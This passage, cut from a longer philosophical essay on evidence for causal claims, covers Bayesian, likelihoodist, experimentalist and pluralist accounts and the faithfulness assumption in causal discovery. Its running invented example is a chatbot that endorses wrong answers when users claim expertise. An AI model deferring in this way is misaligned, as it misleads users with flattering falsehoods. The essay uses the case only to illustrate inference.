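So if a correlation is evidence that I causes D, the hypothesis that I causes D is also evidence for the correlation. Each multiplies the probability of the other by the same factor. In Reiss's medical example, this factor is about 20, but a positive test raises the probability of the disease only from 0.1% to 2%, whereas the disease raises the probability of a positive test from about 5% to 100%.

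The symmetry concerns how two claims bear on each other, and Eagle stresses that it holds even if nobody has learned either of them. In practice, researchers usually find a correlation in data and then infer a cause, rarely the reverse. If a correlation in British records were our only reason to think that smoking causes lung cancer, it would be pointless to cite the causal hypothesis as evidence for that correlation, because we would already know about it.

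*Does Roush show that evidence should be probable?* (Fennell and Cartwright 2009) distinguishes evidence as relevance from evidence as grounds for knowledge. The proof of symmetry concerns only relevance, and does not by itself justify predicting a correlation.

### Three explanations of one correlation

Suppose researchers find in a chatbot's logs that it endorses wrong answers more often when users claim to be experts. The claim may cause the errors. Real expertise may instead be a common cause, because experts mention their expertise and also ask harder questions. Or the correlation may be a fluke of the sample.

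Using invented numbers throughout, suppose the priors of these hypotheses are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation has a probability of 0.9 if the claim causes the errors, 0.9 if expertise is a common cause, and 0.1 if there is no connection. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.04. These add up to 0.58, which is P(E), and dividing each by P(E) gives the posteriors.

The researchers then send the chatbot the same questions with and without the claim, and it makes more errors with the claim. This result has a probability of 0.8 if the claim causes the errors and 0.1 if either of the other hypotheses is true, whether or not we already know about the correlation.

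| | The claim causes the errors | Expertise is a common cause | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood for the correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the correlation | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood for the test with edited prompts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both findings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The correlation is evidence for both causal explanations but does not favor one over the other. Larger logs would not change this as long as both explanations made the correlation equally probable. The test with edited prompts distinguishes between the explanations, and its result lowers the probability of the common-cause explanation well below its prior.

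We can see why by dividing Bayes' theorem for one hypothesis by Bayes' theorem for another, which removes P(E):

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. For the correlation, the ratio between the two causal explanations is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so they remain equally probable. For the edited prompts, it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the hypothesis that the claim causes the errors becomes eight times as probable as the common-cause hypothesis.

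Only the ratio matters, so a finding that is improbable on every hypothesis can still be strong evidence. Eagle imagines a die that is either fair or biased so that a six comes up a third of the time. Five sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 7,776 if the die is fair and 1 in 243 if it is biased. The ratio is 32, so if the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the probability of bias is now 97%.

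In Reiss's terms, the correlation directly supports both causal explanations, and the results from the edited prompts indirectly support one by conflicting with the other. A Bayesian applies one formula to both findings, which also shows how strongly the data conflict with a rival explanation.

### Comparing hypotheses without priors

Nobody measured the priors in the chatbot example, and another researcher could have chosen different ones. Likelihoodists avoid this problem by leaving priors out of their account of evidence. According to their law of likelihood, E favours H₁ over H₂ if and only if P(E | H₁) is greater than P(E | H₂). The statistician Richard Royall, whom Eagle quotes, thinks statisticians should present data as evidence in this way and leave readers to adjust their own beliefs.

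A reader cannot work out what to believe from a likelihood ratio alone. Eagle discusses a set of about 1.7 million mammograms in which the result was abnormal for 87% of women with cancer and 11% of women without it, a ratio of nearly 8. That is about as strong as the evidence from the edited prompts. Yet only 4.4% of the women with abnormal results had cancer, because fewer than 1% of all the women screened had it. Evidence can also favour one poor hypothesis over another. For example, ten sixes in a row favour "the die is fair" over "the die is biased towards ones", although they count against both.

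Likelihoodists also need likelihoods that do not depend on hidden priors. Eagle points out that "the die is biased" covers many possible biases, so the probability of a run of sixes depends on how much weight we give to each one. "Some common cause explains the correlation" is a similar hypothesis. By Cornfield's argument, a gene that doubles the risk of lung cancer cannot explain a ninefold difference between smokers and non-smokers, but a gene that multiplies the risk by 20 might. The probability of the ninefold difference, given only that some such gene exists, therefore depends on the prior probability of each possible gene.

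Huang nonetheless defends likelihoodism for fields where researchers can compare likelihoods only roughly, such as reconstructing the sounds of lost languages. Much of the argument about smoking also relied on rough comparisons. Nobody could put a number on how probable Gilliam's error rates were, but they were clearly a less likely explanation of the figures than a real rise in lung cancer.

### Reiss's objections

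Reiss thinks Bayesians get the order wrong, because a researcher has to know that a fact is evidence before she can decide how to adjust her probabilities. Telling her to collect the facts that raise the probability of her hypothesis doesn't tell her where to look, since facts don't come with probabilities attached. Reiss quotes the Bayesians Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who acknowledge that theirs is a theory of inference from data and don't say which data to accept.

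Eagle's partial answer is that the content of a hypothesis often settles its likelihood. Anyone who understands two hypotheses about a die can work out in advance which rolls would distinguish them. Even without exact numbers, a researcher can look for findings that one hypothesis makes much more probable than another. For example, the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage wanted to know whether people had worked out the available tables of logarithms independently or copied them from a common source. Matching correct entries would have been almost no evidence of copying, because he could expect them either way. But he found the same six errors in all but two of the tables, and concluded that the tables with these errors had a common source.

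We cannot work out how probable a correlation is from "I causes D" alone, as we can work out the probability of a roll from a hypothesis about a die. We also need the kind of background knowledge that Reiss summarises in his list of expected patterns. A Bayesian can add a reason to look first for some of these patterns, which is that the rival hypotheses make them improbable. The two theories therefore work better together than Reiss's criticism suggests.

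Reiss also argues that Bayesians get warrant wrong. Suppose they call a hypothesis warranted when the evidence lifts its probability above 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about whether I causes D, and so starts at exactly 0.5, would then have to accept it on the slightest support. Raising the threshold to 0.6 does not solve the problem. If a correlation has a probability of 0.9 when I causes D and 0.3 when it doesn't, finding one gives

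P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

A correlation alone would then warrant the causal hypothesis, which Reiss thinks is plainly a mistake. He adds that nobody can establish these probabilities empirically, so one can always choose numbers that give the wrong result.

The problem is the figure of 0.3. "I does not cause D" covers both a common cause and no connection. With the likelihoods from the chatbot example, 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.3 only if a common cause is a third as probable as no connection. A researcher who knew this could reasonably be fairly confident in the causal hypothesis after finding a correlation. With the priors in the table, the average is 0.44, and the probability of the causal hypothesis stays below one half. Bayesians can therefore explain why a correlation usually isn't enough, provided they list the rival hypotheses separately.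 But this does not answer Reiss's complaint that nobody can check the numbers.

The existence of aflatoxin is a problem for this view, as it is for hypothetico-deductivism. Reiss observes that the poison could not cause cancer if it did not exist, so learning that it exists must raise the probability that it causes cancer. Eagle suggests a reply when he says that some facts belong so firmly to our background knowledge that they confirm nothing. We already give the existence of aflatoxin a probability of 1, so taking it into account changes no other probability. Huang's condition of relevance, meant to repair Reiss's own theory, is the same Bayesian test.

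A likelihoodist can reply even when the substance is newly discovered. "Aflatoxin exists and causes cancer" and "aflatoxin exists and is harmless" both entail that aflatoxin exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Peter Milne, whom Eagle also quotes, makes the general point that a finding cannot discriminate between two theories that both entail it.

The Bayesian reply creates its own problem. If everything we know has a probability of 1, a correlation we already know about cannot support a new causal hypothesis. Glymour raised this problem with the example of Einstein, who argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Howson proposes to remove the finding from our background knowledge before we judge what it supports. Eagle objects that when there are many similar findings, removing one changes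 almost nothing, so each would seem worthless as evidence. He would remove the similar findings too, with the context of the discussion determining how much to take out. This brings him close to Reiss, for whom evidence always depends on context.

Reiss also objects that Bayesians have no way to distinguish a probability that reflects ignorance from the same probability reached by weighing evidence. Suppose two researchers both give a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that aflatoxin causes cancer. Anna knows nothing about the subject. Ben started at 0.1, because most similar substances are harmless. He then considered a correlation in humans, which confounders might explain, and animal experiments in which some species developed cancer and others did not. Scientists regularly distinguish Anna's situation from Ben's.

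Eagle says that a related objection from the philosopher John Norton is less of a problem for Bayesians who allow different probability assignments on the same evidence. They need not claim that ignorance justifies exactly 0.5. Besides, 0.5 is only one of each researcher's probabilities. Ben knows about specific confounders, so he may think another correlation quite likely even if aflatoxin is harmless, and finding one would change his probability for the hypothesis less than Anna's. But if they give the next result the same likelihoods, their probabilities for the hypothesis will change by the same amount. Reiss is right that the probability of the hypothesis does not show how much somebody knows, though Bayesians have more ways to represent this than he allows.

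### Achinstein's demand for an explanation

Achinstein holds that a slight rise in probability is not a good reason to believe a hypothesis. In *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored by Scientists*, he also objects that the standard theories make it an a priori matter whether one thing is evidence for another, when finding out usually takes empirical research.

A high posterior alone does not give us evidence either. It is very probable that the basketball player Michael Jordan will not become pregnant, and it is just as probable once we learn that he eats Wheaties, a breakfast cereal, but his breakfast is no evidence for it. Achinstein therefore requires an explanatory connection. On his definition, as Reiss reports it, E is "potential evidence" for H only if

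- the probability of an explanatory connection between H and E, given E and the background information, is greater than 1/2;
- E and the background information are true;
- E does not entail H.

"Veridical" evidence also requires H to be true.

In the chatbot example, the probability that the claim causes the errors is 0.47 after the correlation is observed. An explanatory connection requires both statements to be true, so its probability cannot be higher than that. This is below the threshold, so under this definition the correlation is not evidence for the causal hypothesis. It may be evidence for the vaguer hypothesis that either the claim or a common cause is responsible, which has a probability of 0.93. Adding the test with edited prompts raises the probability of the causal hypothesis to 0.87, so that hypothesis can pass the threshold too.

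Now suppose we know that the claim causes the errors. The probability that a new set of logs will contain the correlation is 0.9, and the causal relation would most likely explain it, so the causal hypothesis is evidence for the correlation. The hypothesis also meets the entailment condition, because a cause can fail to produce a correlation.

The two directions differ because of the threshold, not because of explanation, since an explanatory connection between H and E is also one between E and H. Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, suggests that a Bayesian who finds a rise in probability too weak a requirement for evidence can also require a high posterior. With a threshold of 1/2, these two requirements give the same verdicts on the chatbot without mentioning explanation. They also exclude Jordan's breakfast, which doesn't change the probability of anything relevant.

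The requirement of an explanatory connection can also exclude good evidence. Reiss imagines a well-designed study by a team known for careless spreadsheets. We then learn that two groups of graduate students now calculate the team's results independently. This news may give us good reason to accept the study's causal hypothesis. But it neither explains the causal relation nor follows from it, and nothing else explains both. A Bayesian can count the news as evidence because it makes the reported correlation more trustworthy and so raises the probability of the hypothesis.

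Achinstein gives his own counterexamples, meant to show that evidence need not raise the probability of a hypothesis. In one, the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and then the *Washington Post* reports the same. Achinstein says that the *Post*'s report is strong evidence that Clinton will win, even though it leaves the probability at 999/1000. Roush replies that the *Times* report could make the probability 999/1000 only if the newspaper never made mistakes. If the *Times* can be wrong, an independent report does raise the probability.

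In the other, harder example, David takes a medicine that relieves his symptoms within two hours in 95% of cases. Fifteen minutes later he takes a gentler one, which works in 90% of cases and completely blocks the first. Achinstein thinks that taking the second medicine is strong evidence that David will get better, although it lowers the probability from 95% to 90%. Roush answers that a worried friend who already knew about the first medicine would find news of the second slightly discouraging. In *A Challenge to Positive Relevance Theorists*, Achinstein maintains that her criticism fails.

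Roush's answer seems right, and her explanation of why the example is confusing is relevant to causal hypotheses in general. If David recovers, the gentler medicine will have caused it. The news that he took it is therefore excellent evidence about the cause of any recovery, even though it is also weak evidence that he won't recover.

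## Views that ask for an experiment or a mechanism

In the chatbot example, the test with edited prompts could distinguish between two causal explanations that both fit the correlation in the logs. Experimentalists think experiments have this advantage in general. They treat the controlled experiment as the model of good evidence for a causal hypothesis, and judge other studies by how closely they resemble one. Evidential pluralists think researchers must normally establish both a correlation and a mechanism that accounts for it. Both standards require more than Reiss's direct support, which any pattern expected under the hypothesis provides.

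### Mill's method of difference

John Stuart Mill described several methods for finding causes in *A System of Logic* (1843), of which the method of difference is the closest to a modern experiment. An investigator compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it doesn't, where the two are alike in every respect but one. Mill concludes that this one difference is the effect, the cause or an indispensable part of the cause of what happened. His example is a man shot through the heart, who was healthy a moment earlier. Nothing changed except the wound, so the wound killed him.

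The reasoning is hard to fault if the two cases differ in only one way, since nothing they share could explain why their outcomes differ. Mill thought experimenters could meet this condition much more easily than observers, because an experimenter can take a situation she already knows and make a single change to it. A smoker and a non-smoker usually differ in age, income, diet and much else, so a correlation found by observation alone does not meet the method's standard. Doctors cannot find two identical patients either, so in a randomised trial they use chance to decide who gets the treatment, which should make the two groups alike on average in everything else.

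### Woodward's account of causes

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses experiments to say what a causal claim means. On his view, a cause explains an effect when we can say how the effect would change if the cause changed. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field has the strength

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula tells us that doubling the charge would double the field, and that the field is half as strong at twice the distance. The physics behind it also tells us what would happen if somebody bent the wire into a circle, and that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

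In one sense, a storm would not have come if the barometer had shown a different reading, since a different reading would have meant different air pressure. Woodward therefore counts only changes that an intervention brings about. His conditions for an intervention are close to the four given earlier for moving a barometer needle by hand, but they also rule out any correlation between the intervention and the effect's other causes, even a coincidental one. For example, a doctor who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug may by chance give it to the healthier ones, and the result will then mislead her about the drug's effect.

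These conditions use causal terms, so they cannot define causation for somebody who doesn't have the concept. Woodward accepts this, but denies that it makes testing circular. We test some causal claims by assuming others. For example, a researcher testing whether a fertiliser makes plants grow has to know that she didn't also give the treated plants more water, but she doesn't have to know already whether the fertiliser works.

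Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather, but it is not invariant in this sense, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. Invariant relations need not be laws of nature, which is why Woodward thinks that social scientists can explain things without having laws. Consider an equation for the height of a plant,

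Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the amount of fertiliser, X₂ the amount of water and U everything else. The equation may simply summarise measurements. Read as a causal claim, it implies that an extra unit of fertiliser would change the height by a₁. Observed correlations can support the summary while leaving the causal claim open.

### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. Similarly, we learn little about a student who passes an exam that almost everybody passes.

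Suppose researchers send a chatbot many questions twice, with and without the user's claim to be an expert. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ between the two runs anyway. Suppose that on 20 questions the chatbot is right in one run and wrong in the other, and that on 18 of these the wrong answer comes with the claim. If the claim made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of at least 18 going this way would be

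(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰,

or about 1 in 5,000. The numerator counts the ways of getting 18, 19 or 20. The hypothesis that adding the claim increases errors has therefore passed a severe test.

A correlation in the logs could be just as unlikely to arise by chance. It would then be a severe test of the hypothesis that the claim and the errors are correlated, but not of the hypothesis that the claim causes the errors, because the logs would very probably show the same correlation if experts simply asked harder questions.

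Severity does not tell us how probable a hypothesis is. In Reiss's medical example, the hypothesis that a patient is ill passes a fairly severe test when the result is positive, because few healthy people test positive, yet the patient is probably healthy. A defender of severe testing can correctly reply that how well we have tested a claim is a separate question from how often such claims are true, but a patient deciding on treatment needs the answer to both. Severity is more useful for a claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer", where we have no data on how often claims of that kind are true.

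### Can observational studies count?

Reiss objects that experimentalists cannot explain why observational studies count as evidence. By the 1960s doctors had very good reason to think that smoking caused lung cancer, although nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Doll and Hill's survey of doctors and an anecdote about one smoker both fall short of a controlled experiment, so experimentalists need to explain why the survey is much better evidence.

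Woodward's partial answer is that a natural event can count as an intervention, so an observational study that records its results can be as informative as an experiment. Cartwright goes further and argues that researchers need the right kind of variation, whether or not it comes from manipulation. She traces the idea to another of Mill's methods, concomitant variation, in which the effect changes along with the cause. The easiest case is one where the suspected cause varies while the effect's other causes stay constant.

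Some systems provide this variation without any experiment. In a system that Cartwright calls "epistemically convenient", each suspected cause has its own influence, and these influences can vary independently. If researchers also know what the influences are, and that each affects the outcome only through its own suspected cause, they can tell whether a true equation is causally correct. Randomised trials create such an influence by letting something like a coin toss decide who gets the treatment.

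Cartwright's results also show how much a tester has to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that water affects both the number of leaves on a plant and its height in centimetres, while the leaves have no effect on height:

leaves = 2 × water + U and height = 3 × water + V.

U and V stand for other influences. If water, U and V vary independently, and water and U each have a variance of 1, a line fitted to the data will have a slope of 1.2 centimetres of height per leaf (the covariance, 6, divided by the variance of the leaves, 5). If U alone changes, for example because somebody prunes the plant, the height stays the same, which shows that the fitted line is not a causal law. But if water happens to rise by 2 when U rises by 1, the plant gains 5 leaves and 6 centimetres, which matches the slope of the line exactly. To rule out such a coincidence, a tester must hold fixed every other outside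 influence in the system, including those she doesn't know about.

Manipulation seems to solve this problem because an arbitrary choice is unlikely to coincide with a change in the water supply. Cartwright replies that coincidences happen, and that placebo effects and experimenters' biases make it hard to make changes that are arbitrary in the way the test requires. She regards manipulation as a useful method that sometimes fails.

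A test can also lead someone to reject a correct equation. Suppose each unit of fertiliser adds 2 centimetres of height directly and also adds 3 units of root, each of which adds half a centimetre. An equation that lists fertiliser and roots separately should give fertiliser a coefficient of 2. But a gardener who adds a unit of fertiliser will see 3.5 centimetres of growth, and may wrongly conclude that the coefficient is mistaken. She can interpret her result only if she already knows that fertiliser affects roots. An equation that leaves out the roots and gives fertiliser a coefficient of 3.5 is also correct on Cartwright's definition, because it describes fertiliser's total effect rather than its direct effect.

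Mayo's approach suggests another reply to Reiss, which is to break the causal hypothesis into smaller claims and test each one severely. For example, Doll and Hill's survey of doctors severely tested Berkson's suspicion that the use of hospital patients had produced the correlation, even though the survey was not an experiment.

Experimentalists can therefore explain why some observational studies count as evidence. But their explanation is now close to Reiss's, since on both views a study is valuable because of the rival hypotheses it can eliminate. Experiments still have a big advantage, because a well-run trial deals with many confounders at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

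### Russo on invariance

Russo (2010), in *Correlational data, causal hypotheses, and validity*, objects to Woodward's account on the grounds that social scientists usually have to rely on surveys and censuses rather than experiments. She argues that if the account says what causation is, researchers still need a method for finding it, and if it is a method of testing, it depends on experiments and gives these social scientists little help. Imagining an ideal experiment does not help them either, because they still have to work out what the result would have been.

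In a later book, Woodward discussed the observational evidence that Cornfield and colleagues presented against smoking in 1959. They pointed out that the association with lung cancer appeared in both men and women, and among people with different genetic backgrounds, diets and incomes, although its size varied. Woodward calls this "weak invariance". Russo replies that weak invariance differs from invariance under intervention, because it concerns whether a relation is stable across parts of the data, and that it is only one test among several.

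Russo thinks researchers should judge a whole model, including its fit to the data, its agreement with background knowledge and the mechanism it describes. Her example is a study by López, Mompart and Wunsch of death rates in the regions of Spain. Earlier researchers had concluded that differences in health care could not explain regional differences in mortality. López and colleagues separated the supply of medical care from people's use of it. In their model, economic development affected mortality through social development and the supply of care, and the age of the population affected it through the use of care. Russo argues that statistical tests, including tests of invariance, were not enough to validate this model, and that researchers also had to ask whether the mechanism made sense given what they knew about Spain.

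Russo is right that stability across groups does not establish causation. Barometer readings correlate with storms in every country because air pressure affects both. Comparing groups can provide evidence against a confounder present in only some of them, such as a particular diet, but not against one present in all of them. However, Woodward accepts that tests need background knowledge, since he says we must assume some causal claims to test others. His account also makes clear that the Spanish model has to predict correctly how building more clinics would affect mortality, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to build them.

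### Evidential pluralism

Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. Other philosophers soon called this the Russo–Williamson thesis. Shan and Williamson extend it to other fields in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023). They hold that establishing that A causes B normally requires establishing that A and B are correlated, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the size of the correlation. They use "correlation" more strictly than most writers, to mean an association that remains after researchers have allowed for every plausible confounder.

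On their account, to establish a claim, researchers need enough evidence to be confident that it is true and that later findings will not call it into question. They can then use it as evidence for further claims, though they may still be wrong. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as effects that another cause would have produced anyway, and absences. If a trade doesn't take place because the trader's phone is dead, no physical process runs from the uncharged battery to the missing trade.

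The main argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, lists more than a dozen, including several that don't involve confounders. Doctors may treat the two groups in a study differently, or measure their outcomes differently. Researchers may examine so many outcomes that one correlates with the treatment by chance. Two unrelated conditions may have become more common over the same years, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Evidence about mechanisms can help to exclude such explanations, for example by showing which way the causation runs or which confounders to look for.

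Williamson's example is whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. According to Williamson, the International Agency for Research on Cancer still did not treat the causal claim as established, because the evidence for a mechanism was weak and chance or bias seemed a more likely explanation.

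In a later essay, *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, Williamson (2025) connects the thesis with the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. Some associations will always fail to replicate, but this does little harm if scientists have not yet drawn causal conclusions from them. Williamson thinks requiring a mechanism would make scientists more cautious. This seems plausible, but it depends on how strictly they judge the evidence for mechanisms, because it is easy to invent a mechanism for a chance correlation.

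### What evidence is about and where it comes from

"Evidence of a mechanism" can mean evidence that a mechanism exists, or evidence from a particular kind of study, such as a laboratory experiment on cells. The philosopher Phyllis Illari pointed out that the Russo–Williamson thesis is ambiguous between the two. Shan and Williamson adopt her distinction and use the first meaning. In their version of the thesis, researchers have to establish that both a correlation and a mechanism exist, whatever kinds of study they use.

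Shan and Williamson then distinguish association studies, which measure A and B together to see whether they are correlated, from mechanistic studies, which look for features of the mechanism between them. The same study can be an association study for one hypothesis and a mechanistic study for another. Suppose a programme is designed to change people's behaviour, and researchers measure whether it changes their intentions. This is an association study for the claim that the programme affects intentions, but a mechanistic study for the claim that it affects behaviour, because the programme may change behaviour by changing intentions.

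An association study can also provide indirect evidence that a mechanism exists. If a large randomised trial makes confounding and chance very unlikely, something about the treatment must be producing the effect. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, accept that clinical studies can sometimes establish a causal claim without evidence about the details of the mechanism. But this takes several independent, well-designed studies that consistently find a large effect, and they say such cases are rare.

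Illari also asks which mechanism the evidence must concern, and how much evidence is enough. We could require researchers to describe every step from smoke to tumour, to identify a few of the steps, or only to show that some mechanism exists. She defends weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones. Shan and Williamson don't require the details either, but they don't accept a single working pathway as enough, because other mechanisms may counteract it or it may operate in too few people to explain the size of the correlation.

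### Is one of the two enough?

The best-known objection is that scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer before they had established a mechanism. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, finds this objection convincing. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether smoking and lung cancer had a common cause, and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in the ordinary sense. It also suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Defenders of the thesis could say that these measures were only precautions, but Wilde replies that mistaken precautions cost money and damage public trust, so the college would have needed good evidence to justify them.

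Donald Gillies proposes to solve this by weakening the thesis, so that researchers have to establish the correlation but need only make the mechanism plausible. Wilde thinks this creates a different problem, because Russo and Williamson hold that a causal claim explains an effect by pointing to a mechanism that actually exists. If a plausible mechanism were enough, researchers could establish the claim without establishing that the mechanism meant to explain the effect exists.

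Defenders can also say that the statistical studies had already established that some mechanism existed, though nobody knew its details. Wilde doubts that such studies can do this, because they tell us so little about how the cause works. But we often know that something exists before we can describe it. If every causal relation of this kind involves a mechanism, then evidence strong enough to establish that smoking causes cancer also establishes that there is a mechanism. This reply saves the thesis from the counterexample but makes it much less demanding, because researchers with very strong statistical evidence would not need to study the mechanism separately.

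François Claveau argues that economists relied on evidence about mechanisms, rather than a correlation, to establish that stricter rules for unemployment benefits reduce unemployment. He says they had no measure of strictness that they could compare across countries. Shan and Williamson reply that there were correlations within individual countries. In the Netherlands, for example, people moved from welfare into work at a higher rate when the authorities imposed a sanction. Shan and Williamson also doubt that economists had established the claim for countries in general. Part of the disagreement is about labels, since Claveau counts findings from individual countries as evidence about the mechanism behind the general claim.

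Medical history gives a stronger reason not to rely on mechanisms alone. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Parkkinen and colleagues report that this advice led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths, as later comparative studies showed. Doctors also gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a trial found that the drugs increased mortality. Parkkinen and colleagues answer that in many such cases nobody had properly evaluated the evidence for the mechanism. They may be right, but researchers discovered the mistakes by comparing outcomes.

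Reiss has argued that a correlation and a mechanism are not enough to establish a causal claim. Suppose that watching violent television makes some people more violent by encouraging them to identify with aggressive characters, and makes others less violent by putting them off violence. The two effects cancel out exactly, but poverty leads people both to watch more violent television and to behave more violently. There is then a correlation and a mechanism, although television does not increase violence overall. Shan and Williamson reply that researchers would have to allow for poverty, because it is an obvious confounder, and show that the first mechanism outweighs the second. This answers the example as Reiss gives it, but if nobody could have foreseen the confounder, Shan and Williamson would have to rely on their admission that researchers can establish a claim and still be wrong.

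Evidential pluralism is therefore most persuasive as advice for cases where the statistics are inconclusive. When the correlation is small, or the only available studies are observational, evidence about the mechanism can settle whether the relationship is causal. But requiring a study of the mechanism even when several large trials agree could delay useful action for years.

### Applying the standards to a machine

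To explain the chatbot's errors, an experimentalist would use the test with edited prompts. Researchers can come much closer to Mill's ideal than doctors can, because copies of a model are identical, unlike patients. But adding the user's claim to be an expert also makes the prompt longer and may make it sound more confident. To meet Woodward's conditions, the researchers should also try adding other sentences of the same length and tone. To make the test severe, they should use enough questions to rule out chance and decide in advance what counts as an error.

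If an investigator has only the logs of an incident and cannot rerun the system, she could look for a natural intervention, such as a software fault that added a job title to some users' messages regardless of who they were or what they asked.

An evidential pluralist would also ask for a mechanism. Showing that one exists is easy, because a model's answer depends only on its input, its internal computation and any random choices. If carefully matched prompts consistently produce different answers, something in the computation must be responsible. A stricter pluralist would want to know what the mechanism is. Researchers might look for activations that represent the user's expertise, then replace them to see whether the answer changes. Saying that the model has learned to defer to experts would not be enough, since that explanation may be no better supported than the old story about babies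 choking in their sleep.

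## Whether a true causal hypothesis guarantees a correlation

Reiss denies that a causal hypothesis entails a correlation, but he lists correlation among the patterns we may expect if the hypothesis is true. How much a missing correlation counts against the hypothesis depends on how often this expectation fails. The most precise discussion of the question comes from causal discovery, where researchers use algorithms to infer causes from correlations in large data sets.

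### Two assumptions about causal graphs

These researchers draw a causal hypothesis as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Several paths can connect two variables. A path carries no correlation if we hold fixed a variable in the middle of it. For example, if we compare only days with the same air pressure, barometer readings no longer predict storms. A path also carries no correlation if two of its arrows meet at a common effect, unless we select cases by that effect, as happened with Berkson's hospital records.

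Write Z for whatever we hold fixed. The causal Markov condition states that if Z blocks every path between X and Y, then

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z),

so X tells us nothing more about Y. Faithfulness is the converse. It states that if Z leaves a path open, the two probabilities differ.

As Weinberger (2023) explains in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, the Markov condition lets us infer from a correlation that the variables are causally connected, though not how. Faithfulness lets us infer from the absence of a correlation that they are not causally connected. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the two assumptions as "no correlation without causation" and "no causation without correlation", respectively.

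Weinberger thinks the Markov condition is plausibly true in general, provided that the graph doesn't leave out a common cause, although physicists and philosophers still argue about whether it holds in quantum mechanics. But the condition is too weak to identify causes alone. If a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, no two variables ever have all their paths blocked, so the Markov condition can't rule the graph out, whatever the data. Only faithfulness excludes such a graph when some of the variables turn out to be independent. Faithfulness is also our reason to expect a correlation when I causes D.

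### Causal paths that cancel

In a well-known example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equally large, women who took the pill would have thrombosis as often as women who didn't.

The chatbot can illustrate the arithmetic, again with invented numbers. Let I be how strongly a user claims to be an expert, R how long the chatbot reasons before it answers, and D how far it endorses a wrong answer. We standardise all three, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that

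R = 0.75 × I + U and D = 0.6 × I − 0.8 × R + V,

where U and V are independent influences. The claim makes the chatbot more inclined to agree, but it also makes it reason for longer, which reduces errors. The total effect of I on D is the direct effect plus the product of the effects along the other path:

0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.8) = 0.

With no confounder, the total effect equals the correlation, so I and D are uncorrelated. An experiment that changed only the user's claim would also find no average change in the errors. The claim still meets Woodward's minimal condition for a cause, because changing it while holding the length of reasoning fixed would change the errors. A researcher who thought to compare conversations with equally long reasoning would find a correlation of about 0.42 between I and D.

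An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would miss the effect and also mistakenly conclude that endorsing a wrong answer affects how long the chatbot reasons. It would conclude this because these correlations are exactly what we would find if I and D were independent causes of R. We can reject this conclusion because the reasoning comes first, but many data sets contain no information about timing.

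Now change −0.8 to −0.7. The total effect becomes 0.6 − 0.525 = 0.075, and faithfulness holds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.075² ≈ 1,400

conversations, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the direct path were the only one, about 20 would be enough. With 100 conversations she would detect the weaker correlation only about 11% of the time.

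### Is cancellation too unlikely to matter?

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed much of the theory of causal discovery, defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation is extremely improbable. The possible values of the three coefficients in the example form a three-dimensional space. The combinations that cancel exactly lie on a surface in that space, which has no volume (in mathematical terms, it has measure zero). If the coefficients were chosen at random, the probability that they would cancel exactly would therefore be zero.

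The argument does not cover coefficients that nearly cancel. In the example, the total effect is between −0.075 and 0.075 whenever the last coefficient is between −0.9 and −0.7. That coefficient can range only from about −1.37 to 0.47, since otherwise D could not have a standard deviation of 1. If all values in that range were equally likely, about 11% of the time a researcher would need more than 1,400 conversations to have a good chance of finding the correlation.

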